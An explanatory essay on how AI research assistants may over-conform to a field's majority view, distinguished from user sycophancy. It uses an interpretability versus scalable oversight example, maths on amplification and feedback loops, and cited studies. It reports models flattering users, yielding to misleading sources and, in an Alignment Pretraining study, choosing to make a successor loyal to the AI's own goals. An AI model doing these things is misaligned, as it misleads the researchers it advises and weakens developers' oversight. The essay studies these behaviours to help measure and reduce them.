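# Conformity of AI research assistants to a field's prevailing consensus

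## Agreeing with a field and agreeing with a user

An AI research assistant is a language model, working alone or as an agent with tools, that helps people search literature, propose or rate ideas, run experiments or write up results. When a researcher asks one for a judgment, such as which project to take up next, two tendencies can bias its answer. User sycophancy is the tendency to favor what the researcher appears to believe or want. Consensus conformity is the tendency to favor a field's prevailing consensus, the views and research priorities most common in its literature, more than the evidence warrants.

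Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Daniel, ask the same assistant which alignment project to start. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Ruth favors interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Daniel doubts that interpretability will produce useful results and leans towards scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Both mention their view when they ask. Suppose also that most of the alignment literature favors interpretability.

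A purely user-sycophantic assistant recommends interpretability to Ruth and scalable oversight to Daniel, with plausible reasons for each. A purely consensus-conforming assistant recommends interpretability to both. Ruth gets the same advice either way, so she cannot tell which assistant she has. If the assistant disagrees with Daniel, he can rule out flattery, but he still does not know whether it disagrees because of the evidence or because most papers favor interpretability.

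### Two agendas and an open question

Interpretability and scalable oversight are research agendas, each with its own problems, methods and standards of success. An interpretability researcher might look for the internal features that become active when a model gives a false answer, then switch them off to see whether the answer changes. Someone working on scalable oversight might ask how a reviewer with no time to read a huge AI-written program could catch a flaw in it, perhaps by having a second AI system argue against the first. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a map of the field's agendas, lists Google DeepMind safety teams for both, though DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight".

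The choice between them is open enough that Daniel's doubt is reasonable. In support of Ruth's view, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that interpretability can be used to check whether alignment training had its intended effect and to direct adversarial testing at specific failure modes. It also acknowledges that a wrong or incomplete interpretation could create false confidence, and that the resources interpretability requires may grow faster than model capabilities. Some interpretability researchers have doubts too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a group of them reported disappointment with the progress of the more ambitious version of the work, including their own.

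It is hard to establish what most researchers in a field think. Interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about interpretability, black-box evaluations (tests of a model's behavior that don't look inside it) and governance research. But interviews and publications can suggest different priorities. Arb Research, which compiled a map of AI safety research agendas, admits that it mostly captures work that people can already write up as papers. Consensus conformity concerns the emphasis of the literature, whether or not most experts would endorse it, because models learn from the literature.

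### What goes into an assistant's answer

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents and acquires most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of France. A model with only pretraining is likely to continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany. After further training on questions paired with good answers, it replies "Paris", a fact it learned in pretraining. Training on human feedback usually follows. The model writes several answers to each prompt, annotators rank them, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. Developers then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

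The usual explanation of user sycophancy is that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers in the area for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 88.7 percent agreed that training on these preferences is the primary cause. Conformity to a field's consensus doesn't require raters who prefer agreement, because it can start in pretraining, where more of the text expresses the majority view.

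*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes an assistant as drawing a hypothesis $h$ from a distribution $P(h \mid K, q, D)$, where $K$ is the literature and knowledge base, $q$ is the research question and $D$ is the data so far. Daniel's opinion enters through $q$ and the majority's opinion through $K$.

So a remedy for sycophancy can leave conformity to consensus unchanged. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, writing on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, advise researchers to withhold their preferred answer until the assistant has given its own. If Daniel does this, a sycophantic assistant has no stated preference to agree with, but a consensus-conforming assistant still recommends interpretability.

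### Varying the user and the literature separately

To tell the two tendencies apart, an experimenter has to independently vary the user's stated view and the majority view in the literature, which gives four conditions.

| User's stated preference | Majority view in the literature | Purely user-sycophantic assistant | Purely consensus-conforming assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Interpretability | Interpretability | Interpretability |
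| Scalable oversight | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Interpretability |
| Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Interpretability | Scalable oversight |
| Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight |

When the user holds the majority view, both assistants give the same answer, so a study of only such users, however large, cannot separate the two tendencies. The difference shows only when the user disagrees with the field, as Daniel does in the scenario described and as Ruth would if the literature leaned the other way.

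Real assistants probably mix the two, and the design can measure how much of each there is. Suppose that with a pro-interpretability literature, the assistant recommends interpretability to Ruth 90 percent of the time and to Daniel 60 percent. With the literature reversed, the figures fall to 40 and 10 percent. Changing the user changes the rate by 30 percentage points, and changing the literature changes it by 50. An experimenter who compared only Ruth under the first literature with Daniel under the second would see a gap of 80 points, but could not tell how much of it came from the user and how much from the literature.

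Not all of the 50 points are consensus conformity, because agreement among researchers who reached their views independently is itself some evidence, and a sensible assistant should move with it a little. Studies of user sycophancy face a similar difficulty. Atwell and colleagues, whose 2025 work Ye and colleagues describe, handle it by counting only the shift towards the user that exceeds what a Bayesian reasoner would make on the same evidence. The literature half of the design needs the same subtraction, but there is no agreed figure to subtract for a question like Ruth and Daniel's.

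There are at least three ways to vary the majority, and they differ in how close they come to the real thing. The cheapest is to state it in the prompt. For *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), experimenters added a line reporting that one, three, five or nine experts, friends or other models had all given a certain answer. They made that answer match the correct label only half the time, so that across the experiment the reported opinions carried no net information. (A model with no means of knowing this could still reasonably give weight to nine experts.)

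In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models documents with contradictory facts about fictional people, places and products, so the models couldn't rely on pretraining knowledge. All 13 tended to side with the newspaper with the larger circulation or the account with more followers. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's usual preference for the more credible one.

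Neither method changes what the model learned in training, which is where a lean towards the literature would mostly come from. Testing that would require changing the training text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) suggests this is feasible. Its models typically began to treat an implanted false fact as true after further training on between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens (word fragments) each. Implanting a majority opinion is a different task, which would require, say, two matched corpora with equally good arguments, one in which four in five papers favor interpretability and another in which four in five favor scalable oversight.

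Studies already cover the user half of the design. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics with simulated users who agreed, disagreed or were neutral. They separated positions that an assistant kept with all three users from positions that changed to match the user's. The median rate of sycophancy, or mirroring the user, was 50 percent when users asked directly for an opinion and 79 percent when they argued a side. Timoneda randomly assigned political identities to users across 7,500 conversations with six systems. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position for every user.

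An assistant is right to hold firm on those two topics. If it also holds firm on whether to start an interpretability project, it might be using sound judgment or just counting the papers on each side, and a test that varies only the user can't distinguish between the two.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) provides the best evidence that deference to users and deference to other sources are different behaviors. Kumar and Chopra took trivia questions that models answered correctly and added a note endorsing a wrong answer, crediting it either to a "verified source" or to the user, who claimed to be an expert. The verified-source note overturned 45 to 88 percent of the correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most models it had a larger effect than the user's endorsement.

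In the open models, Kumar and Chopra computed the average change in internal activity that each kind of note produced, then subtracted that pattern while the model was answering. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by about 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by 11. The two effects were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users by 37 points, about as much as removing the user pattern did (34). A model that has learned not to defer to users can therefore still defer to a misleading source. This is only an analogue of Daniel's problem, because one note marked "verified" in a prompt is not a majority or a body of literature, and a model can conform to consensus without any cue in the prompt.

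### Why sycophancy tests can reward consensus conformity

Most research on sycophancy has looked at agreement with a user, not with a field. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy from 2023 to 2026 and sorted the behaviors in them by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly, as in open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. With subdivisions, this gives eight categories, all defined in relation to the user. The largest, with 44 papers, covers models that give up a correct answer in favor of a user's error. The clearest exception among the 70 is work by Pitre and colleagues (2025) on AI agents that copy one another's answers in a debate.

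The review covered only papers that use the word "sycophancy", so it shows how researchers use that term. Other researchers may have studied deference to a literature under a different name. Searching for "conformity" is not a reliable way to find their work, because in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) and *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) the word means yielding to peers whose answers appear in the prompt.

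When the problem is defined relative to the user, a common test compares the assistant's answer when the user states a view with its answer when the user states none. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind, the model's own independent evaluation of the same opinion or action. The comparison detects flattery well, but it misses any lean already in the baseline. Suppose the assistant recommends interpretability 95 percent of the time to someone with no stated view and 93 percent of the time to Daniel. The test would show two points of sycophancy, which is close to perfect. If the evidence supports something nearer an even split, the test has missed a lean of more than 40 points.

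Another standard test has the user push back without offering new evidence and counts how often the assistant abandons its first answer. A consensus-conforming assistant does very well on this test. When Daniel objects, the assistant repeats its case for interpretability, and the evaluator records resistance to social pressure. Developers' published rules do not exclude this kind of conformity either. Since February 2025, OpenAI's specification for its models has included an instruction not to change stance solely to agree with the user, and an assistant that gives everyone the majority view fully complies.

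Some sycophancy tests use a majority opinion as the answer key. A study by Myra Cheng's team, summarized by Stanford University (2026), included 2,000 prompts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's consensus went against the poster in every case, and an assistant that sided with the poster was counted as sycophantic. This standard is sensible for personal disputes, but if it were used to judge advice on choosing a research agenda, an assistant that always agreed with the field's consensus would get a perfect score.

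An assistant's firmness with a user also does not show why it is firm. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models, all well behind current systems, with simulated users who expressed doubt about climate change, vaccines and evolution. In single exchanges about climate change, none of the models retreated. Llama's use of consensus-asserting language roughly tripled under strong skepticism, while Mistral's barely changed. Cheon traced Mistral's result to its internal activity, from which a simple classifier could tell skeptical from neutral prompts only 72 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for Llama. Both models stood up to the user, but only Llama was countering the doubt, which Mistral's internal activity hardly reflected.

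### Similar, derivative or popular

Critics of AI research assistants often confuse three properties of the assistants' output. Suppose a hundred researchers each ask an assistant for a project, and an evaluator collects the hundred proposals.

The evaluator can measure how much the proposals resemble one another. If they are more alike than a hundred human proposals on the same question would be, that is homogenization. This can happen without any deference to the majority, since an assistant that gave everyone the same eccentric idea would be an extreme case of it.

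Closeness to sources is how similar each proposal is to the nearest existing paper. If an assistant lightly reworded a paper that nobody cites, its proposal would be derivative but not popular.

Consensus conformity is about preference for the popular, which is the hardest of the three properties to measure. Counting how many proposals fall within the majority agenda is easy, but deciding whether that number is too high requires a judgment about what the evidence supports. The other two measurements don't require this judgment.

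*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) distinguishes two problems. It warns that outputs may start to look alike, and it describes a deeper problem in which agents will favor well-known methods, highly cited papers and established frameworks. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) groups both under homogenization, along with the claim that models trained on the same literature discount unconventional work. The two problems may well occur together, but evidence that outputs look alike does not show that agents favor established work, or vice versa.

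Daniel's case shows how much the two can differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) divides interpretability into six research orientations, ranging from automated analysis of millions of features in the largest models to theory-driven work on small ones. An assistant could give a hundred researchers proposals spread across all six, with no two alike and none close to a published paper. The proposals would pass any test of diversity or originality, but every researcher, including Daniel, would end up with an interpretability project.

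## How the majority view in a literature comes to dominate an assistant's answers

Suppose that, of the papers that take a side on Daniel's question, 60 percent favor interpretability, 30 percent favor scalable oversight and 10 percent favor a third agenda. An assistant could match this balance by recommending the three agendas to 60, 30 and 10 percent of the researchers who ask. That would be a crude way to give advice, but the majority view would have no more weight in the answers than in the papers. The assistant amplifies the majority view when it recommends interpretability to more than 60 percent of those researchers.

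A simple model covers the range of possibilities. If view $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the literature, its share $q_i$ of the assistant's answers is proportional to $p_i^{\gamma}$:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_j p_j^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the assistant exaggerates the differences between the views' shares. With $\gamma = 1$, the shares don't change. With $\gamma = 2$, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, or about 78, 20 and 2 percent after rescaling. The ratio of the majority view to the smallest one rises from six to one in the papers to 36 to one in the answers.

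| Exponent | Interpretability (60% of papers) | Scalable oversight (30%) | Third agenda (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| $\gamma = 3$ | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Always the top answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An exponent below 1 would favor minority views. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which answers can be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset. Amplification therefore needs an explanation. Pretraining supplies the starting shares, human feedback in post-training can push $\gamma$ above 1, and an assistant that gives every user its single most likely answer ends up in the bottom row.

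### Frequency in the training text

During pretraining, a model does best if it gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the training data. If "the most promising agenda is" leads to "interpretability" in six documents out of ten, the model should ideally give "interpretability" a probability of 60 percent. In this idealized form, pretraining makes the majority view the most likely answer, but no more likely than its share of the data.

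A view's share of the training text may differ from its share of the research literature, because training text also includes news stories, forum threads and blog posts. A view that its supporters repeat in many places can therefore outweigh one that appears in a few technical papers.

There is some evidence that models pick up the balance of opinion in their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those models expressed on eight policy issues. The three model families in the study had separate training corpora. Most base models, which have had only pretraining, also showed the pattern, so it does not depend on post-training. But eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't establish that the training text caused the models' stances.

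Establishing that training text causes a model's answers to change requires training models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this for text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems chose misaligned actions, and in the other's they chose aligned ones.

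Each model then played an AI assistant choosing between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. Some scenarios came from articles and had matching synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would generalize.

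| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The training text clearly affected the model's choices, but the amount of text does not explain the results. Aligned examples lowered the misaligned rate by 36 points on the article scenarios, while the same volume of misaligned examples raised it by only 6, to about the level of random guessing. Timing also mattered, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding aligned examples only in the last tenth of training. If developers save research papers for that stage as high-quality text, the literature could influence an assistant's answers more than its volume suggests.

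The effect of the aligned examples persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, while the model trained with aligned examples did so 9 percent of the time. But the model trained with misaligned examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a simple frequency account predicts.

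These results are not yet evidence about preferences between research agendas. The scenarios tested how an AI assistant would act, and the added documents were about AI systems in similar situations, so a model could learn from them what role to play. Papers that favor interpretability instead describe what researchers think, and a model could learn that most researchers hold a view without adopting it. The added text was also one-sided and closely tailored to the test, with about 2,800 documents for each article scenario. A test for consensus conformity would need something like the matched corpora described earlier.

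### A preference for familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and they are more inclined to believe it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate assistants' answers share this tendency, which they call typicality bias. For a given prompt, they model the reward for an answer $y$ as

$$R(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log b(y)$$

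plus a noise term that is the same for every answer and cancels out later. Here $u(y)$ is how useful the answer really is, and $b(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives it, which stands in for how typical the text is. The weight $\alpha$ is positive if raters favor typical text among equally useful answers.

Post-training looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the base model. A second weight, $\beta$, sets the penalty for moving away. The standard solution to this problem multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$. The logarithm in the reward then turns into an extra power of the base probability, so the trained model gives each answer with a probability $a(y)$ that follows

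$$a(y) \propto b(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta} \, e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

The exponent on $b(y)$ is the $\gamma$ of the simple model. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, and $\gamma$ equals 2 when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. A stronger bias or a weaker penalty raises $\gamma$.

An answer's usefulness can outweigh its rarity. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with a base probability of 10 percent would become as likely as one at 60 percent if the usefulness term favored it by a factor of 36. But when raters see no difference in usefulness, that term is the same for every answer, and typicality determines which is more likely. Few raters can judge whether interpretability or scalable oversight is the better bet, so typicality could strongly affect advice on research agendas.

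To check that $\alpha$ is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful, with estimates for $\alpha$ of 0.57 and 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. Going from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised an answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. Across four more preference datasets and five base models, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 points more often than chance. (One of those datasets used ratings from GPT-4 instead of people.)

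The derivation is sound, but it doesn't give a value of $\gamma$ for any real assistant. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. $\beta$ also depends on the developer. The value of 2 is only an illustration. The estimates of $\alpha$ may also be too high, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful.

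Several answers can express the same view, so favoring the most likely answers doesn't necessarily favor the majority view. Suppose a base model has ten possible answers, each with a probability of 10 percent. Six recommend interpretability, three recommend scalable oversight and one recommends the third agenda. All ten are equally typical, so raising their probabilities to any power leaves them equal, and the three views keep their 60, 30 and 10 percent. To get 78, 20 and 2 percent, either raters would have to find the majority view more familiar however the assistant phrased it, or each view would need the same number of equally likely phrasings. Both are plausible, but the HelpSteer result doesn't establish either.

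Reward models may also favor one answer where human raters have no clear preference. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of six reward models with average human ratings of 750 answers to open-ended questions, using 25 ratings per answer. The scores matched the ratings less closely for answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of those answers higher anyway, post-training will favor it, whether or not it is the most common answer.

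### Narrowing before preference training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a model's answers are already very alike before preference training begins. If typicality bias were the main cause, most of the increase in similarity should come after that point. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from four open models after each stage of post-training. After the first stage, instruction tuning on example answers without ratings, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.7 for most queries, on a measure with a maximum of 1. Preference training and the stage after it raised the average only modestly, and the queries with the most uniform answers stayed largely the same.

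Base models already seem to have some of this uniformity. When Fortier and colleagues gave a base version of Llama 3.1 the start of a sentence containing a metaphor about time, its completions varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, 87 percent of the completions compared time to a river. Two other base models compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of completions.

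They also tested whether instruction tuning can create a favorite answer or only strengthen an existing one. For each of five topics, they added a single metaphor to the training examples:

- When it used the comparison the model already favored, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92 percent of the answers.
- When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1 to 12 percent.
- When it used an odd comparison to food, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up. For the time metaphor, it took five to seven repetitions.

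The strongest answers gained the most, as they would with $\gamma$ above 1, even though no rater had expressed a preference for familiar text. Removing typicality bias from human feedback might therefore leave much of the amplification in place. It is less clear what determines the starting shares. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining text could not by itself predict which answers a model would converge on. This is evidence against treating $p$ as a simple count of papers, although the analysis concerned metaphors, which may behave differently from research advice.

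### One answer for each user

A researcher who asks which project to start will often get one recommendation. If the assistant always gives its most likely answer, everyone who asks gets the majority view, however small its lead. Suppose three agendas have 34, 33 and 33 percent of the papers. With $\gamma = 2$, the leading agenda's share rises to only 35 percent, but an assistant that always picks the top answer recommends that agenda to everyone.

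A model's temperature setting controls how readily it picks less likely words, so it partly determines how often the model departs from its most likely answer. If the answer is a single word, a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as $\gamma = 2$, and a temperature near zero gives the most likely answer every time.

Zhang and colleagues found that an assistant could approximate a wider distribution of answers than it gave when asked directly. They counted how often each US state appeared in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. When they asked directly for states, a few, such as California and Texas, kept coming up. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, the average over ten trials was close to the frequencies in RedPajama (a divergence of 0.12, where 0 would be an exact match). This remedy, asking the assistant to state probabilities, is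 called verbalized sampling.

Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended queries and sampled 50 answers to each query from each model at a temperature of 1. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same query was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. When they raised the temperature to 2 and used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

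Different models also gave similar answers, with the average similarity between two models' answers ranging from 71 to 82 percent. For each query, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers from all the models. These came from about eight models on average, though all 50 could have come from one model if each model's answers had been distinctive. The 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main groups, the larger one about rivers and the other about weavers. If research advice is similarly uniform, Daniel will learn little by asking a second assistant.

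These figures need a human comparison, because people answering the same question would also resemble one another. The randomly paired answers, with similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, can't provide one because they mostly answered different queries. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares 300 human and 300 model-written reviews of the same ten books and finds the human reviews less alike. Asking for originality may not close such a gap, since *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found similar ideas across five models even when the prompts asked for original ones.

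The "Artificial Hivemind" result from Jiang and colleagues is evidence of homogenization. It is weaker evidence of conformity to consensus, because they didn't compare the models' most frequent answers with the most common ones in any body of text. They also leave the cause open. Possible causes include pretraining data, post-training and contamination by other models' output.

### Which views gain and which lose

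In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) define generative monoculture as a narrowing of a model's outputs relative to its training data on some attribute, such as the sentiment of a book review. For 742 books, they compared human reviews from Goodreads, which were probably in the training data, with reviews written by models. Each book's average sentiment was scored from 0 to 1. The averages for human reviews spanned the full scale, while those for a chat version of Llama 2 were mostly above 0.85.

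Those reviews narrowed towards praise, whatever most readers thought of the book. Under the $p^{\gamma}$ model, a book that most readers disliked should get an even larger share of bad reviews from the assistant, but Llama tended to praise it. Wu and colleagues suspect that post-training caused this, since people may prefer positive text. In code, narrowing was sometimes an improvement, because correct and efficient solutions were more common in the models' output than in the human sample.

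In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for solutions to climate change to see which views become more common after post-training. They compared base and post-trained versions of eight families of open models, sampling 50 answers to each of 64 differently worded prompts. They extracted keywords from the answers and sorted them into 48 topics, then used a statistical model to separate the effect of post-training from differences between model families and prompts.

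Renewable energy had the largest increase, with log-odds of appearing in an answer 3.8 higher in large post-trained models than in small base models, an odds ratio of about 45. Peter and colleagues describe this as almost 50 times more likely, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If renewable energy appeared in 20 percent of a base model's answers, an odds ratio of 45 would raise that to about 92 percent, which is still a very large change but less than five times as often. Socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems became less likely to appear.

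Answers also became narrower after post-training in a second test, on poverty and homelessness. Universal basic income and worker retraining came up more often, while landlord reform and pension reform came up less often.

These are the clearest measurements of particular ideas gaining and losing ground, but they compare post-trained models with base models, not with what climate or poverty researchers have published. The prompts also had to differ slightly, since base models complete text and post-trained models follow instructions. The direction of change doesn't always fit a simple preference for the majority. Nuclear energy became less common after post-training in the open models, yet it appeared much more often in the answers of four commercial and other leading models. Either those models mentioned nuclear energy at a different rate before post-training, or their developers' training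 pushed them in a different direction. If the same happens in alignment, two assistants trained on the same papers could favor different research agendas.

### From causes to research advice

Researchers have measured parts of all three causes. Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text and saw behavior change. Zhang and colleagues measured the preference for typical text in ratings. Both Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues measured how often direct questions lead to the same few answers. The link from typicality bias to amplification is derived from assumptions and depends on them, and the claim that these causes together favor a field's most popular agenda is inferred from studies of other subjects. None of these studies measured both how common each view was in a research literature and how often an assistant recommended it.

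If someone did, the same formula would give an estimate of $\gamma$. For any two views,

$$\gamma = \frac{\log(q_1/q_2)}{\log(p_1/p_2)}$$

If twice as many papers favor interpretability as favor scalable oversight, and an assistant recommends interpretability four times as often as scalable oversight to researchers who state no preference, then $\gamma$ is 2. Repeating the calculation for many pairs of agendas would show whether one exponent fits them all. If the assistant instead favored certain agendas regardless of their share of papers, as Llama favored praise, the estimates of $\gamma$ would vary widely.

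It would be safest to sample papers published before assistants came into wide use, since assistants' advice may now influence what researchers publish. A value above 1 would establish amplification but not consensus conformity, because the evidence might justify some of the amplification.

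## What a shared lean does to a field's choice of problems

Suppose a hundred alignment researchers each ask which project to start, and they all use a sycophantic assistant that always endorses what the user already prefers. If sixty favor interpretability and forty favor scalable oversight, the field splits 60 to 40, just as it would have without the assistant. Some of the researchers are wrong and are now more confident than they should be. But the two groups disagree as much as they did before, and results from either group can still expose the other's mistakes.

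A consensus-conforming assistant pushes all hundred people towards interpretability. If it persuades one in four of the 40 scalable oversight supporters to switch, and moves nobody the other way, the split becomes 70 to 30. Each of the ten who switched heard a reasonable case for a reasonable agenda, so no single conversation would look alarming, and the problem would be visible only in the overall split.

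Flattery also harms a field as a whole. It can prolong a disagreement that the evidence should have settled, and if nearly everyone in the field shares a mistake, a flattering assistant will repeat the mistake to them. But flattery doesn't move a divided field towards one side.

### Why a hundred advisers can count as two

People usually guard against one adviser's mistakes by asking several. How well this works depends on whether the advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose $N$ advisers each estimate how promising interpretability is. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

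$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Each adviser's error is the sum of a part that all the advisers share, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a part specific to that adviser, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging the estimates partly cancels the specific parts, so their contribution shrinks as $N$ grows. The shared part is the same in every estimate, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

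With $N = 100$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the variance is $0.505\sigma^2$, about what two independent advisers would give.

| Correlation between advisers' errors | Variance of the average of 100 | Equivalent number of independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.01\sigma^2$ | 100 |
| 0.1 | $0.109\sigma^2$ | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | $0.505\sigma^2$ | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | $0.901\sigma^2$ | 1.1 |

Adding advisers barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent advisers can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between advisers. At a correlation of 0.5, ten thousand advisers are equivalent to about two independent ones.

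Researchers who treat agreement as confirmation are doing something similar to averaging the advice their field receives, though nobody averages it formally. If Daniel hears that ninety colleagues' assistants all recommended interpretability, he may reasonably feel outnumbered, even though he has learned little more than he would from one or two of them. How much more he has learned depends on $\rho$, which is hard to estimate for research advice. The similarity between different models' answers can't be used as an estimate, since the answers may also be similar because they are right.

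A sycophantic assistant errs toward its users' views. If those views fall on both sides of the truth, the errors partly cancel across the field, and $\rho$ is low.

### How a lead can grow

Correlated advice does more damage if the projects it produces become the literature that the next assistants learn from. A small model gives a sense of the speed. Let $s_t$ be the larger agenda's share of new projects in round $t$, and let assistants decide a fraction $a$ of the projects in the next round. They amplify the larger agenda with the exponent $\gamma$ introduced earlier, while everyone else keeps to the current split:

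$$s_{t+1} = (1-a)\,s_t + a\,\frac{s_t^{\gamma}}{s_t^{\gamma} + (1-s_t)^{\gamma}}$$

Suppose interpretability starts at 60 percent of projects, assistants decide 30 percent of new projects, and $\gamma$ is 2. In the first round, the assistants recommend interpretability 69 percent of the time. The other 70 percent of projects still split 60 to 40, so interpretability's overall share rises to about 63 percent. The next round starts from that share.

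| Round | Larger agenda's share, $\gamma = 1$ | Larger agenda's share, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 66% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |

The model does not represent which agenda is better. Interpretability gains because it was ahead, and scalable oversight would have gained just as quickly with the same lead. A purely sycophantic assistant would have the same effect as $\gamma = 1$, because it would return the researchers' own split.

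All the numbers are illustrative, and some of the assumptions exaggerate how fast the larger agenda's share grows. The model treats the latest round of projects as the whole literature, but real assistants also learn from older papers. If each round instead added a quarter to the existing literature, and everyone responded to all of it, the first round would raise the larger agenda's share of the literature by about 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.8. The model also assumes that people who ignore assistants copy the current split, so nobody learns from results or looks for a neglected problem.

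Independent funders could slow the loop. Suppose they choose 20 percent of the projects, in place of people who copy the current split, and divide them evenly between the two agendas. The larger agenda's share then levels off at about 72 percent. If the funders choose 30 percent, as many as the assistants do, the larger agenda's lead slowly shrinks.

Decisive results could break the lean faster. Suppose interpretability has reached 70 percent of new projects when a series of experiments discredits it, and only 30 percent of the researchers who choose for themselves now pick it. The assistants, still drawing on the old literature, recommend it 85 percent of the time. Interpretability still falls to 46 percent of new projects, and from then on the assistants amplify its rival.

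*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a similar loop in beliefs. Each user takes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and also consults an AI adviser that learns from all the users. The users treat the adviser as an independent source, but its view is partly based on theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The adviser then learns from the resulting beliefs and passes them back to the users.

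Suppose there are $N - 1$ users. The adviser gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the adviser's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group locks in to a false value if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

New measurements don't correct the group's early errors, because each user's own evidence accumulates at a steady rate while the confidence circulating in the feedback loop grows exponentially. Those errors end up outweighing all later evidence.

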